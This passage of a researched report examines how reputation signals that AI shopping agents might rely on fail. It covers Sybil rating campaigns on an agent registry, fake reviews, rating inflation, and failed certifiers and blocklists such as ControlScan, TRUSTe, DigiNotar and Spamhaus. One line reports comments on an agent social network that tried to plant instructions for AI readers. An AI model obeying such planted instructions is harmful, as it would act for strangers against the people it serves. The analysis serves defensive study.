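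The reviewers' behaviour strengthens the suspicion. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 wallets with the same funder wrote 21,863 ratings, about three quarters of the ratings there. On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets through a program on the blockchain. Each wallet scored ten agents 100, and 79 of the wallets did nothing after that. The funding test ignores wallets first funded through such a program, so it can also miss campaigns.

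Among agents that also had other ratings, suspected Sybils raised scores by a median of 11 points on Ethereum but lowered them by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. Xiong and colleagues think much of this activity was automated seeding of reviews across many agents.

### Repairs for the registry

Xiong and colleagues propose changes to both the list of agents and the ratings. The registry would separate live agents from placeholders and give each label a fixed unit and range. It would replace the plain average with a median or an average that leaves out extremes, and cap each reviewer's influence. (One reviewer on Base had rated the same agent 1,181 times.) Reviewers would have to show a verifiable payment or task. Their influence would depend on a deposit or on how much they had paid, and wallets with shared funding would count as a group.

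The study did not include building or testing these repairs, so their effects have not been measured yet. Verified payments would probably help, but a seller can fund purchases by fake customers and get the money back through the sales. If the payment service keeps 5% of each sale, a false review of a $40 pump costs $2 instead of a fraction of a cent. That would deter someone who wanted thousands of reviews, but perhaps not a new shop that wanted ten.

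Some fixes would also make things harder for honest newcomers. If a reviewer's influence depends on how much they spent, a new shop's few small customers will count for little compared with an established shop's large ones. Grouping wallets by funder could mean that a dozen real customers of one payment company are counted as a single reviewer.

The first draft of the standard, *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), included a different protection. It required an agent to authorise a customer to leave feedback when accepting the customer's task. This would have kept strangers from sabotaging a competitor's score, but it would not have stopped an agent from authorising its own fake customers, and a later draft included a warning that Sybil attacks would still be possible. The system that Xiong and colleagues measured did not require this authorisation.

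### Karma on Moltbook

A score can be uninformative even if nobody tries to manipulate it. Moltbook is a social network for AI agents, which earn points called karma. For *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026) had a language model, Gemma-4-31B, grade three comments by each of Moltbook's 5,000 most active commenters. The grades had almost no correlation with karma (r = 0.02) or with upvotes (r = 0.03). Median karma was 117 for agents with low grades and 116 for those with high grades.

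This result depends on grades assigned by a model. Chard and colleagues had a second model, Claude Sonnet, regrade 3,306 of the comments, and the two sets of grades agreed closely (r = 0.85). Random error is therefore unlikely to explain the result, but both models could prefer the same style of writing, and the study includes no comparison with human judges. Three comments are also a small sample of an agent's work. Even if half the variation in the grades were noise, though, correcting for it would only raise the correlation from 0.02 to about 0.03.

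The grades measured the quality of comments, not whether an agent would honor a deal. Most of the low-graded agents wrote low-effort or self-promotional comments, and the judge found only 18 attempts to plant instructions. Karma may still separate active agents from ones that nobody reads, but a sample of the most active agents can't show this. Within this sample, an agent that treated karma as evidence of good information would have gained almost nothing from it.

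### Fake reviews for human shoppers

Reviews meant for human readers have a longer record of manipulation. *Five Stars Only* (Osborne, 2026) describes markets that operate openly, often on Facebook, where Amazon sellers and businesses on Google Maps offer free products or commissions for five-star reviews. Specialised websites also sell reviews written by people or bots.

*The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) identified about 1,500 Amazon products whose sellers were recruiting reviewers in private Facebook groups, and tracked the products' ratings, reviews and sales ranks. Buying fake reviews was associated with a significant but short-lived rise in the average rating and number of reviews.

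Sellers may buy reviews at the same time as they advertise or cut prices, so higher sales during a campaign wouldn't prove that the reviews caused them. The researchers therefore used a brief period when Amazon changed its policy and deleted far more reviews than usual. They compared products that the deletions affected differently and concluded that manipulated ratings had a large causal effect on sales.

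After sellers stopped buying reviews, their products' average ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews rose, especially for newer products. This suggests that most of the products were poor and that the false reviews had misled buyers, rather than mainly helping good new products get noticed.

Those buyers were people, and a seller might gain even more by misleading agents, since small differences in star ratings strongly influenced the models in the mock shop experiment. Nobody seems to have measured this in a real shop.

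Filters don't reliably stop purchased reviews from appearing. The British consumer group Which? went undercover with brokers who sell reviews. Its fake reviews of a fake business appeared on Google, even though Google had told the group that automated systems scan every review before publication. Reviews appeared more slowly on Trustpilot, a large review platform.

### Trustpilot's own figures

Trustpilot removed 7.8 million fake reviews in 2025, or 11% of all reviews submitted, according to Business Quarter's *AI discovery increases scrutiny of review integrity* (2026), which summarises the company's latest transparency report. Automated systems made 91% of the removals. In 2024, Trustpilot removed 4.5 million fake reviews, or 7.4% of those submitted that year, according to the Italian news agency 9colonne.

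The increase could mean that there were more fake reviews, that Trustpilot got better at finding them, or both. The figures also don't show how many fakes remain. If Trustpilot caught 90% of them, about 1.4% of the reviews still on the site are fake, and if it caught half, about 12% are. An outside researcher could estimate the share it catches by posting harmless test reviews and counting how many survive, as computer scientists did with phishing sites and blocklists.

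Trustpilot has a commercial interest in how these figures look, and AI has increased that interest. Business Quarter reports that Seer Interactive, in a study for Trustpilot, examined 804,491 AI-generated answers about 1,926 brands and found that they cited Trustpilot at least twice as often as any other review site. In September, Trustpilot launched features to help businesses show up in AI search (Trustpilot, 2026). The company sells services to the businesses under review and also decides which of their reviews to remove.

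The Italian Competition Authority fined Trustpilot €4 million in March 2026. According to the authority's *Trustpilot to pay a €4 million fine for unfair commercial practice* (2026), the company did not adequately check whether reviews were authentic, including some it had labelled as verified. Its review collection services also let businesses choose which customers to invite. Trustpilot (2026) strongly disagrees with the finding and says it will appeal.

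Choosing whom to invite can distort a rating even if every review is genuine. Suppose the pump shop has 80 happy customers who would each give it five stars and 20 unhappy ones who would each give it one. Its average across all customers would be 4.2. If the shop invites only the happy customers, all of them write reviews, and four unhappy customers write reviews without an invitation, the average is 4.8. An agent that checked only for fake reviews would miss this distortion.

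### Inflated ratings and gamed popularity

Ratings can also lose their meaning because honest reviewers become more generous. In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2022) studied years of ratings from an online labour market and found that average scores rose more than improvements in the work could explain. They attribute the rise to reviewers not wanting to harm the person they are rating. Once most workers have nearly perfect scores, four stars can lose someone a job, so reviewers give five, which raises the average again.

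Rating inflation makes a fixed threshold less useful over time. If 60% of good sellers and 20% of bad ones have at least 4.5 stars, a good seller is three times as likely as a bad one to meet that threshold. If inflation raises those shares to 95% and 80%, a good seller is only about 1.2 times as likely to meet it, and an agent that requires 4.5 stars will accept most bad sellers. Comparing sellers with others on the same platform would work better, as long as reviewers still give better sellers slightly higher scores.

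AI reviewers may not be subject to the same social pressure, but the company that runs them might be if it does business with the sellers. The ERC-8004 ratings were also clustered. Most of those on BNB Smart Chain were between 70 and 80, and the most common rating on Ethereum was 100. Automated reviews and generous reviewers could explain this equally well.

Popularity is another kind of open score, and a site's owner can raise it without posting reviews. Security tools have sometimes treated sites on lists of the most visited websites as safe. In *Tranco*, Le Pochat, Van Goethem and colleagues (2019) tested four such lists, from Alexa, Cisco Umbrella, Majestic and Quantcast, and were able to manipulate all of them. A single web request was enough to change a site's rank on Alexa's list.

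Le Pochat and colleagues built a replacement called Tranco, which combines several lists of popular sites and averages them over 30 days by default. An attacker therefore has to manipulate more than one list for longer, but a new honest site also takes longer to rise because a few days of high rankings hardly change its average. A site that really is popular can still be harmful, because fraudulent shops can buy visitors through advertising.

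### What defences cost honest newcomers

Deleting fake reviews is the defence with the best evidence from a real market. He et al. found that Amazon deleted about half of the reviews of products whose sellers had bought reviews, but took more than 100 days on average. By then, the sellers had benefited from the extra sales. Faster deletion would probably remove more genuine reviews by mistake, which would matter most to new shops. Losing one genuine review barely affects a shop with 1,000 reviews, but it removes a quarter of the record of a shop with four. Search engines face a similar choice when they penalise sites for manipulating their rankings.

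Researchers have tested other defences only in simulations or on small networks. AgentValve, for example, limited losses from fake identities but rejected many ordinary payments.

Chard and colleagues tested defences in Cairn, a service in which agents rate web pages, tools and one another after using them. It is closer to a website rating than ERC-8004 is. Each rating runs from 0 to 1 and loses half its weight every three days. If n is the total weight of the ratings and g is their weighted sum, Cairn calculates

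confidence = n / (n + 3)

score = confidence × (1 + g) / (2 + n) + (1 − confidence) × 1/2

A site with no ratings has a score of 0.5 and a confidence of zero, which lets an agent distinguish an unknown site from an average one. One rating of zero lowers the score only to 0.458, so a single malicious reviewer can't ruin a new site's score. But ten fake reviewers could raise the pump shop's score to 0.82 in a day, unless Cairn made it hard to get the access keys that reviewers need.

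The short half-life is a bigger problem for small shops. Cairn doesn't recommend anything with a confidence below 0.3. A shop that got one perfect rating every week would never reach a confidence above 0.29, so Cairn would never recommend it. The shop with ten fake reviews would stay eligible for almost nine days. A half-life of three days may suit a software tool that agents use every hour, but a shop that sells a few pumps a month would need a much longer one.

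In Chard and colleagues' simulations, Cairn's scores stayed accurate as long as most reviewers were honest. Dishonest reviewers gave everyone else zero, and when they approached half of all reviewers, nearly all honest agents got bad scores. This agrees with the theoretical results on Sybil attacks.

The simulations also tested what happens when agents act on the scores. Cairn identified almost all the liars when agents chose partners at random (accuracy 1.00, where 1 is perfect) or chose highly rated ones more often (0.94). Accuracy fell to 0.07 when agents refused to deal with anyone below a fixed score and confidence, because they collected no new evidence about the agents they avoided.

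A strict filter protects the agent that uses it but leaves everyone with less information. It also shuts out honest new shops, because confidence in them starts at zero. A company with many agents could instead let them make a small share of their cheap purchases from unrated shops. Some of that money would go to fraudsters, but honest shops could build a record.

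## Case records of certifiers that failed

Case records, such as court filings and investigators' reports, sometimes reveal what went on inside a rater, which measurements of seals and scores rarely do. They can show which check a certifier skipped, who noticed and what happened next. They can't show how common such failures are, because there are no case records for certifiers that do their job or cheat without getting caught. Many records also contain only allegations, because the certifier settled without admitting them.

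### Seals for sites that failed the scan

ControlScan, an American company, began selling website seals in about October 2005. Visitors who clicked on a seal saw a window from ControlScan that named the site and described what the company said it had verified. The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, alleged in its *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2010) that ControlScan had often checked little or nothing.

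| Seal | What it told visitors | What ControlScan often did, according to the FTC |
|---|---|---|
| Business Background Reviewed | Personal information is safe with this site | Checked the address, ownership and domain registration, but not security |
| Privacy Protected | ControlScan has reviewed the site's privacy statement and practices | Checked only that the site had posted a privacy policy |
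| Privacy Reviewed | ControlScan has reviewed the site's privacy policy | Gave the seal to sites that had failed to post one |
| Registered Member | The site is working towards the card industry's security standards | Gave the seal to sites with a possible severe flaw and didn't require repairs |
| Verified Secure | ControlScan verified the site today | Scanned the site once a week |

ControlScan gave the Registered Member and Privacy Reviewed seals to sites that had failed to qualify for a better one. Because a Registered Member seal meant that ControlScan's own scan had found a problem, an agent that knew this could have treated the seal as a warning, while one that read only the seal's window would have taken it as a sign that the site was trustworthy.

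Checking a seal with ControlScan would have exposed a copied badge, but not this problem, because the misleading statement came from ControlScan itself. The date on the seal didn't show when the site was last reviewed, because every seal displayed the current date whether or not anyone had looked at the site. For three of the five seals, ControlScan often did no further review after issuing them.

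ControlScan settled without admitting the allegations. The FTC's *Stipulated Final Judgment and Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2010) required it to pay $750,000 but suspended the payment because the company couldn't afford it. The founder, Richard Stanton, gave up $102,000 in a separate settlement, according to the FTC. ControlScan also had to write to every company that had received one of the five seals since January 2007. ControlScan had already discontinued four of the seals, and sites could keep the fifth, Verified Secure.

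The FTC did not say how many sites were involved. The retail technology columnist Evan Schuman reported that sites paid about $130 to $1,300 a year for seals of this kind. At those prices, Stanton's $102,000 equals a year's fees from roughly 80 to 800 sites. In *FTC: Web Site Security Seals Are Lies*, Schuman doubted that the settlement would change much.

### Reviews that TRUSTe didn't do

The FTC accused TRUSTe, the privacy certifier in Edelman's study, of failing to recheck sites after they had qualified. TRUSTe promised to recertify every member each year, looking for changes such as new uses of personal data or a new owner. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, it skipped the annual review more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. One member could account for several of those missed reviews.

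TRUSTe (2014) replied that the lapses affected clients with multi-year contracts and made up less than 10% of the reviews due in that period. That percentage and the reported number of lapses can both be right if more than 10,000 reviews were due. TRUSTe's chief executive, Chris Babel, said the company had reviewed most of these clients every other year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014).

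The FTC did not allege that the unreviewed companies had broken TRUSTe's rules. The case therefore shows that a site could keep its seal without the promised check, but not that this harmed any visitor.

The FTC also objected to how members described TRUSTe. Before TRUSTe became a for-profit company in July 2008, it required members to call it an independent nonprofit in their privacy policies. It announced the change but kept recertifying sites that hadn't updated this description, and some still called it a nonprofit in late 2013. An agent checking who paid the certifier could have read the wrong answer on a certified page.

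Under the FTC's *Decision and Order* of March 2015, TRUSTe paid $200,000, which is less than $200 for each missed review. TRUSTe neither admitted nor denied the allegations. For ten years it also had to send the FTC sworn reports on its certification programme for children's sites.

Two years into that period, New York's attorney general settled a case with TRUSTe about the same programme. TRUSTe was supposed to check that children's sites didn't let other companies track their visitors. According to the law firm Hunton, it allegedly left most or all of its 32 customers' children's pages out of its scans. When a scan found tracking software, TRUSTe allegedly accepted the customer's word that the software was legal. InfoLawGroup's *NY AG Settles with TRUSTe Over its COPPA Safe-Harbor Program* (2017) reports that TRUSTe agreed to pay $100,000 and scan a substantial portion of its clients' sites.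 Some of these failures may have predated the FTC's order, so they don't prove that the order had no effect.

### Grades and dues at the Better Business Bureau

The Better Business Bureau (BBB) is a network of American and Canadian nonprofits that grade local businesses from A-plus down. Businesses can also pay to become accredited members. Until November 2010, the grading formula gave members extra points, so paying for membership could raise a business's grade.

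In November 2010, ABC News reported that business owners in Los Angeles had tested the Better Business Bureau's rating system by paying dues for invented companies. They paid $425 for one named after the Palestinian organisation Hamas, and it received an A-minus, according to Consumerist's *AG Says Ratings Not Trustworthy After BBB Gives A- To "Hamas"* (2010). Carmen Tellez, who owned a real party entertainment company, said its grade rose from C-minus to A-plus within 24 hours of her paying $395. Her account appears in the Los Angeles Times' *Better Business Bureau says it will change its rating system* (2010).

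The BBB's spokeswoman replied that it had never hidden the extra points, and that members earned them by being vetted and agreeing to its standards. That would be a good reason for the points if the vetting worked. The invented companies are evidence that it sometimes didn't, but critics submitted only a handful of them, so we can't tell from these cases how many real members had undeserved grades.

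The BBB apologised for accepting the fake companies and promised to stop giving members higher grades within a week. Connecticut's attorney general, Richard Blumenthal, had demanded this change and welcomed it, but he warned in his office's *Attorney General Announces BBB To Stop Awarding Ratings For Cash* (2010) that the BBB still lacked the resources to verify much of what businesses told it.

The national council later audited the Los Angeles chapter three times and expelled it in March 2013 after a two-year investigation, the council's first expulsion in 25 years. The chapter's chief executive said that it had only followed national policy, which denied the top grade to businesses that didn't pay (Los Angeles Times, *Better Business Bureau expels Los Angeles area chapter*). KPCC's *Southern California Better Business Bureau expelled from national organization* reports that the chapter's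 chairman had already given notice that the chapter was resigning and denied widespread problems.

The expelled chapter renamed itself the Business Consumer Alliance and kept the businesses it had accredited as members. Those businesses could also keep using the BBB seal and be accredited again later, so an agent that checked for the seal the day after the expulsion would have found no difference.

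### How certificate authorities work

Web certificates have a stricter system for removing a failed certifier. To get a certificate, a site's owner generates a pair of cryptographic keys, keeps the private key secret and sends the public key to a certificate authority. The authority checks that the owner controls the domain, for example by asking them to put a particular file on the site, and then signs a statement that links the domain name to the public key.

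Every browser relies on a list of root certificates from authorities its maker accepts. When the browser connects to a site, it follows a chain of signatures from the site's certificate to one of those roots. The site's server must also prove that it holds the private key that matches the certificate. If either check fails, the browser shows a warning instead of the page.

Nearly every authority on the list can sign a certificate for any domain. An attacker who breaks into the weakest one can therefore impersonate a site that buys its certificates from another.

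### DigiNotar

In 2011, an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and produced false certificates. The security company Fox-IT investigated, first for DigiNotar and then for the Dutch government. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) is the final account of that investigation. The intruder entered DigiNotar's network on 17 June, reached the certificate-issuing servers on 1 July, and produced the first false certificate on 10 July. The investigators identified 531 false certificates but could not rule out others.

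Prins (2011) reported in *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* that all of DigiNotar's certificate-issuing servers belonged to one Windows domain, so a single weak password gave access to all of them.

On 19 July, a routine check at DigiNotar found certificates that didn't match its office records. The company revoked those it could find and believed it had contained the problem. But it missed a certificate for Google's domains, and from 4 August an attacker used that certificate to intercept traffic between Google and its users. The interception affected about 300,000 internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran.

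Browsers could check with DigiNotar's server whether a certificate was still valid. The server normally returned "good" for a certificate missing from its records, and Prins found that the false Google certificate was missing. DigiNotar did not know this certificate existed, so its server returned the wrong answer for almost four weeks.

A Gmail user in Iran exposed the attack on 28 August by posting a warning from Google's Chrome browser on a support forum. Chrome had a built-in extra check for Google's own certificates, but not for those of most other sites. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, removed DigiNotar's root two days later. A week after that, it blocked the root explicitly, because a signature from another authority could have made the certificates valid again (Mozilla, 2011).

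Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011) explains why Mozilla made its removal of DigiNotar permanent. One reason was that DigiNotar had revoked false certificates six weeks earlier without telling Mozilla, even though some were for Mozilla's own browser add-ons site. Another was that nobody knew how far the breach extended. The intruder had altered records on the servers, so logs without signs of a breach could not rule one out.

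DigiNotar's honest customers, including lawyers, notaries and Dutch ministries, had to replace certificates that browsers no longer accepted. The Dutch government withdrew its trust in DigiNotar on 3 September, and a court declared the company bankrupt on 20 September.

### Symantec and Entrust

Later removals were slower. In 2015, Google discovered that staff at Symantec, one of the largest certificate authorities, had issued unauthorised test certificates, including one for google.com. In January 2017, the researcher Andrew Ayer found more improper certificates in public records. Google concluded that Symantec had failed to supervise partner companies that had issued at least 30,000 certificates. Symantec called this exaggerated, saying that only 127 had been wrongly issued and that they had harmed nobody.

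In 2024, Entrust was slow to revoke many certificates it had issued with a missing detail, although the rules set short deadlines. No impostor was known to be involved. That June, Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new Entrust certificates, citing several years of such failures and unkept promises to improve.

| | DigiNotar | Symantec | Entrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | An intruder issued false certificates and DigiNotar didn't warn browser makers | Improper certificates and weak supervision of partners | Repeated rule violations and late revocations |
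| Who exposed it | A Gmail user, through a check in Chrome | Google and an outside researcher, using public records | Browser makers and outside reviewers, in public incident reports |
| Time until removal | 2 days after the warning became public | About 21 months from Ayer's report to full removal from Chrome in October 2018 | Under 5 months from Google's announcement |
| Customers' sites | Had to replace certificates at once | Had to replace certificates in stages or show a warning | Kept existing certificates until they expired, then needed another issuer |

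Browsers acted faster against DigiNotar partly because somebody was using its false certificate to intercept email, whereas Symantec and Entrust posed a less immediate risk. Symantec was also so large that removing it overnight would have put warnings on a large share of the web. Mozilla delayed its last step in 2018 because too many popular sites still hadn't replaced their Symantec certificates.

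The large authorities also lost less. Symantec sold its certificate business to a rival, DigiCert, for about $950 million, and Entrust sold its own to Sectigo in early 2025. In Strausz's model, a certifier caught lying loses all its future fees, and of these three, only DigiNotar came close to losing that much.

Google has kept removing authorities that repeatedly break the rules. In May 2025 it announced that Chrome would reject certificates that Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan or Netlock of Hungary issued after 31 July. As with Entrust, existing certificates continued to work.

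### Certificate Transparency

The records Ayer searched come from Certificate Transparency, a system Google's engineers designed after the DigiNotar attack. It addresses the problem investigators faced there, that the only full list of certificates was on servers an intruder could alter.

Before issuing a certificate, an authority sends a preliminary version to several public logs run by different organisations. Each log returns a signed receipt that commits it to publishing the entry, normally within a day. The authority puts the receipts in the final certificate. When a browser connects to the site, it checks the receipts and refuses the certificate if too few come from logs it accepts. Chrome has required this for new certificates since April 2018. Safari followed later that year, and Firefox did so on desktop in 2025.

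The logs are append-only, so an operator can add entries but can't change or delete one without leaving evidence. The log's program computes a short fingerprint of each entry, called a hash, which changes if the entry changes. It hashes the fingerprints in pairs and repeats this until one is left, and the operator signs that one. To prove that a certificate is in the log, the operator supplies one fingerprint for each round of pairing. A log with a billion entries needs only about 30 fingerprints, because 2³⁰ is slightly more than a billion. A similar proof shows that today's log contains everything in yesterday's.

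It is then up to each domain's owner to have a monitoring service search the logs for new certificates that name the domain, and to ask the authority to revoke any that nobody at the company ordered. At DigiNotar, the intruder made the Google certificate on 10 July, and the attack began on 4 August. If browsers had required receipts from the logs then, the certificate would have worked only if it had been logged, which would have given Google more than three weeks to notice it before the attack.

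The system doesn't prevent false certificates, and it protects only sites whose owners watch for them. It works because each false certificate harms someone who can recognise it as false. Google, for example, knows which certificates it has ordered.

No one is watching the log for a fraudulent pump shop. The shop's owner really did request the certificate, so the log entry is correct. Buyers learn about the fraud later, one at a time, and could not have found it in the log. Kaur and colleagues' program therefore had to visit each site it found through a log. A log can help more directly when a fraudster registers a name that resembles a famous one, because the dishwasher's manufacturer could search for names like its own.

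### A second company called Stripe

Browsers used to display the company name from an Extended Validation certificate beside the web address, often in green. In 2017 the security researcher Ian Carroll lawfully registered a company called "Stripe, Inc" in Kentucky and obtained an Extended Validation certificate for it. Browsers then showed his site under the same name as the payments company Stripe, which is incorporated in Delaware. Some versions of Safari showed the company name in place of the web address.

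The authority, Comodo, had checked the company correctly, because different American states can register companies with the same name. It still revoked the certificate in 2018. An authority can therefore revoke the certificate of a site that passed its checks, although this site existed only to demonstrate the problem.

Chrome and Firefox moved the company name out of the address bar in 2019, to a panel that few people open. Google's researchers had found that users didn't act more cautiously when the name was missing. We can't tell from one demonstration how often criminals used the trick, but a fraudster could have afforded it.

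Browsers stopped displaying the company's name because people ignored it, but a program need not. The certificate still contains the company's registration number and place of registration. An agent that had the dishwasher manufacturer's correct number could tell the real company from a namesake. If it compared only names, it would make the same mistake as a person, and it might do so more often if it gave extra weight to famous names.

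### Public records and the power to remove

ControlScan and TRUSTe had no equivalent of Certificate Transparency or a browser's list of trusted roots. Outsiders could see the seals but not the scan results or the dates of real reviews, so TRUSTe's lapses went on for about seven years. When regulators acted, they could demand payments and promises, but browsers kept showing the seals. The BBB is an intermediate case, since its national council could expel a chapter, but the expulsion took more than two years and left the businesses' seals in place.

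These cases are too few to prove that public records and the threat of removal keep certificate authorities honest. Certificate authorities are also easier to check than privacy certifiers, because a domain's owner either ordered a certificate or didn't, while good privacy practice is a matter of judgement.

A public log of seals could still expose some of the same failures. If certifiers had to record every inspection, and agents ignored any seal without a recent entry, TRUSTe's missed reviews would have shown up as gaps, and ControlScan could not have renewed a seal just by changing the date. A certifier could still record an inspection it never did, so the log would need surprise checks like those on Gujarat's auditors. Entries for security scans would also have to leave out the results to avoid helping attackers.

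Someone would also have to be willing to drop a certifier that failed. AI developers could do this by having their agents stop trusting its seal, as browser makers do with certificate authorities. But if most honest shops carried the seal, dropping it at once would cut agents off from those shops, so developers might take as long to drop it as browser makers took with Symantec.

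## Case records of raters that decide which sites are reached

A bad certifier misleads people who trust its seal, but a rater can also harm a site that has done nothing wrong if browsers, mail servers or advertisers follow its list by default. Few people know which company supplies their browser's warnings, and a site's owner often learns about a listing only after visitors have stopped coming.

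Companies may have more reason to adopt a strict list than to check it for mistakes. In 2011, Google forfeited $500 million for letting Canadian pharmacies advertise to Americans. LegitScript's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2025) explains that penalties like this make platforms want someone to screen their advertisers, a service LegitScript sells. A platform that wrongly rejects an honest pharmacy usually loses only that pharmacy's business.

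The same four questions apply to each dispute: who chose the rater, what its criteria were, how a site could get a mistake corrected, and who gained from the listing. Several records contain mostly one side's account.

### A false alarm at Immich

Immich is free photo-storage software that people run on their own servers instead of using a service such as Google Photos. In October 2025, browsers began showing a full-page red warning on the project's immich.cloud sites. The warnings came from Safe Browsing, according to *Google flags Immich sites as dangerous* (Rasmussen, 2025).

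Browser makers, rather than site owners or most users, choose Safe Browsing. Google offers it free, and Chrome and Firefox use it. Google uses algorithms and user feedback to compile its lists of deceptive pages, malware and unwanted software. In its *Web Risk advisory*, Google acknowledges that it could misidentify a safe site as risky.

Google notified Immich that some pages tried to trick users into doing something dangerous. It listed the addresses of test versions of the software but didn't explain what was deceptive about them. Rasmussen guesses that Google mistook them for imitations of the project's own demonstration site. Flagging these addresses put the warning on the whole domain, including a server that supplies map images. That server still seemed to work, because Immich's software requests the images in the background. Whether a flag stops an agent may therefore depend on how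 the agent fetches the page.

To appeal, the developers had to create a Google account and request a review through Search Console, Google's service for site owners. Google cleared the domain a day or two later but didn't fix whatever had caused the mistaken flag, and it flagged the domain again as soon as the developers put up a new test version. They then planned to work around the problem by moving the test versions to a separate domain.

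There is no evidence that Google flagged the domain because it competes with Immich. Rasmussen reports that other self-hosted projects have had similar problems, which suggests an automated mistake. When many people run the same program, identical login pages appear on unrelated domains, which can look much like a phishing campaign.

A site owner may not know whose list to appeal to. In a 2026 thread on Apple's developer forum, *Possible increase in false positive “Fraudulent Website Warning” detections in Safari*, one developer describes a fraud warning that appeared only in Safari, while Google's tools showed no problem. The developer moved the product to a new domain, which Safari flagged within hours, and suspects that the warning carried over through a redirect from the old address. Following redirects would help a rater catch fraudsters who keep changing domains, but it would also stop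 an honest owner from escaping a mistaken warning by moving to a new one.

### Spamhaus and e360

Site owners who sue a blocklist operator may gain little even if they win. Spamhaus is a nonprofit that lists network addresses it associates with spam. Internet providers that choose to use the list block email from those addresses, so a listed sender can lose access to many inboxes at once. In 2006, e360 Insight, an email marketing company in Chicago, sued Spamhaus for repeatedly listing it. The company said it was a legitimate marketer, while Spamhaus considered it a spammer.

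Spamhaus, then based in Britain, withdrew its answer to the suit and accepted a default judgment. The court awarded e360 the full $11,715,000 it had asked for. Most of that was for work e360 said it would have won from prospective customers. e360 valued that work at $9,250,000, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *e360 Insight, LLC et al v. Spamhaus Project, The*, and nobody had challenged the figure.

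The court also issued an injunction, which Spamhaus didn't obey. e360 then asked the judge to hold Spamhaus in contempt and have its domain name suspended. Suspension could have cut off the mail servers that looked up addresses through that domain. The judge refused in Kocoras (2006), *e360 Insight vs. The Spamhaus Project*.

An appeals court upheld the default judgment in 2007 but threw out the injunction and the damages. It found that one statement from e360's side wasn't enough to prove the loss (FindLaw's *e360 Insight v. The Spamhaus Project*). The lower court then awarded $27,002. e360 had gone out of business by the time the appeals court reduced the award to $3 in 2011 (Justia's *e360 Insight, Inc. v. Spamhaus Project*).

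Because Spamhaus had defaulted, the courts never decided whether e360 was a spammer, so the case isn't evidence either way about whether Spamhaus made a mistake. But the suit took five years and ended in a token payment, which shows that a lawsuit is a poor way to correct one. The first award also shows how a lawsuit could frighten a small rater into removing sites that belong on its list.

Internet providers and their customers gained if the listing kept out spam. Spamhaus had no marketing business that would have benefited from e360's losses.

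### Paying to leave a mail blocklist

Other blocklists can profit directly from their listings. UCEPROTECT, a mail blocklist, removes an individual address for free after seven days without spam, but charges owners who want to be removed sooner. It also has broader lists that can cover a provider's whole network, so an honest customer may be listed because others on the network sent spam.

UCEPROTECT's removal fee rewards mistakes. If a list charged $100 for quick removal and one in 20 wrongly listed owners paid, every 1,000 mistakes would bring in $5,000. UCEPROTECT's defenders can point out that its fee is optional and helps pay for a service that mail servers use for free. Under a 2012 guide to good practice from the Internet Research Task Force, a group that studies how the internet works, such lists must not charge for removal or for faster handling of a request.

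Mail server operators can limit this abuse by dropping a list that blocks too much wanted mail. AI developers could likewise drop a rater that excludes too many honest sites, but only if they found out about the sites their agents had missed.

### PharmacyChecker and the "Not Recommended" list

Certification can keep companies out of a market when certifiers' judgements determine who can advertise. The National Association of Boards of Pharmacy (NABP), which represents the boards that license pharmacies in American states, publishes a list of "Not Recommended" websites. PharmacyChecker, which accredits online pharmacies around the world and compares their prices, appeared on the list even though it doesn't sell drugs.

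In 2019, PharmacyChecker sued NABP, LegitScript and three other organisations, alleging that they had conspired to suppress competition (PharmacyChecker, 2019). It complained about the list, about disparaging articles and advertisements, and about NABP's control of the ".pharmacy" web domain. It said its traffic and income had then fallen sharply.

LegitScript has power because other companies choose to rely on it. By September 2026, it had certified more than 10,000 websites and recorded more than 140,000 pharmacy sites as breaking the rules, according to Rijo (2026), in *LegitScript tops 10,000 certified websites as health ad gatekeeper*. Online health companies must pass checks that draw on those records before they can advertise. The U.S. District Court for the District of Oregon noted that LegitScript is also the only private verification service for online pharmacies that NABP recognises.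 PharmacyChecker therefore argues that a competitor helped decide whether it could reach customers. LegitScript denies that the two compete directly.

The defendants argue that the list protects the public. Importing prescription drugs for personal use is illegal in most circumstances, and the US Food and Drug Administration says it can't ensure the safety of medicines bought from foreign websites. The defendants say PharmacyChecker's main business is helping Americans break this law. From 2015 to August 2021, about 56% of its revenue came from people in the United States clicking links to foreign pharmacies.

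PharmacyChecker replies that its business is legal and helps people find safe medicines they can afford. PharmacyChecker's *The Lawsuit to Stop the Conspiracy* accuses drug companies of funding campaigns that mislead the public about imports. But PharmacyChecker also has a financial interest in the pharmacies it recommends. It charges them for accreditation and for each click, and LegitScript alleges that the site shows the highest bidder first (Simon (2026), in *PharmacyChecker.com LLC v. LegitScript LLC*).

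NABP described listed sites as either acting illegally or not following best practices, which made its criteria hard to test. In 2021, a New York court reasoned that such a statement can't be literally false if either half is true, but it let a false-advertising claim against NABP proceed because the list was plausibly misleading (Tushnet (2021), in *industry group’s safety/risk/legality claims were plausibly false or misleading*). An agent reading the label couldn't have told whether a site sold counterfeit pills, linked to a licensed pharmacy in Canada, or just fell short of NABP's own standards.

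Courts have disagreed about whether PharmacyChecker can bring an antitrust claim. In March 2023, the New York court ruled that it couldn't, because its business was almost entirely aimed at helping people break the law. That ended the antitrust claim against NABP in that court. In March 2024, the same court again refused to dismiss the false-advertising claim, and PharmacyChecker said in May 2025 that it was still pursuing it.

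The claim against LegitScript had moved to Oregon, where the court let it continue. A federal appeals court agreed in May 2025, holding that a company can sue over harm in a legitimate market even if it built its business by unlawful means. The Supreme Court declined to hear LegitScript's appeal that October. In the latest ruling, on 27 January 2026, Judge Michael Simon dismissed counterclaims that PharmacyChecker's statements about imports had damaged LegitScript's business, but allowed LegitScript to revise them.

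More than six years after the first complaint, the courts were still mostly deciding which claims could go ahead. None of these rulings decided whether the organisations conspired or whether the site belonged on the list.

### NewsGuard's scores for news sites

NewsGuard sells ratings of news websites to readers, advertisers and technology companies. Readers who install its browser extension have chosen the rater, but people who read a site that lost advertising because of a low score probably haven't, and may not know the score exists.

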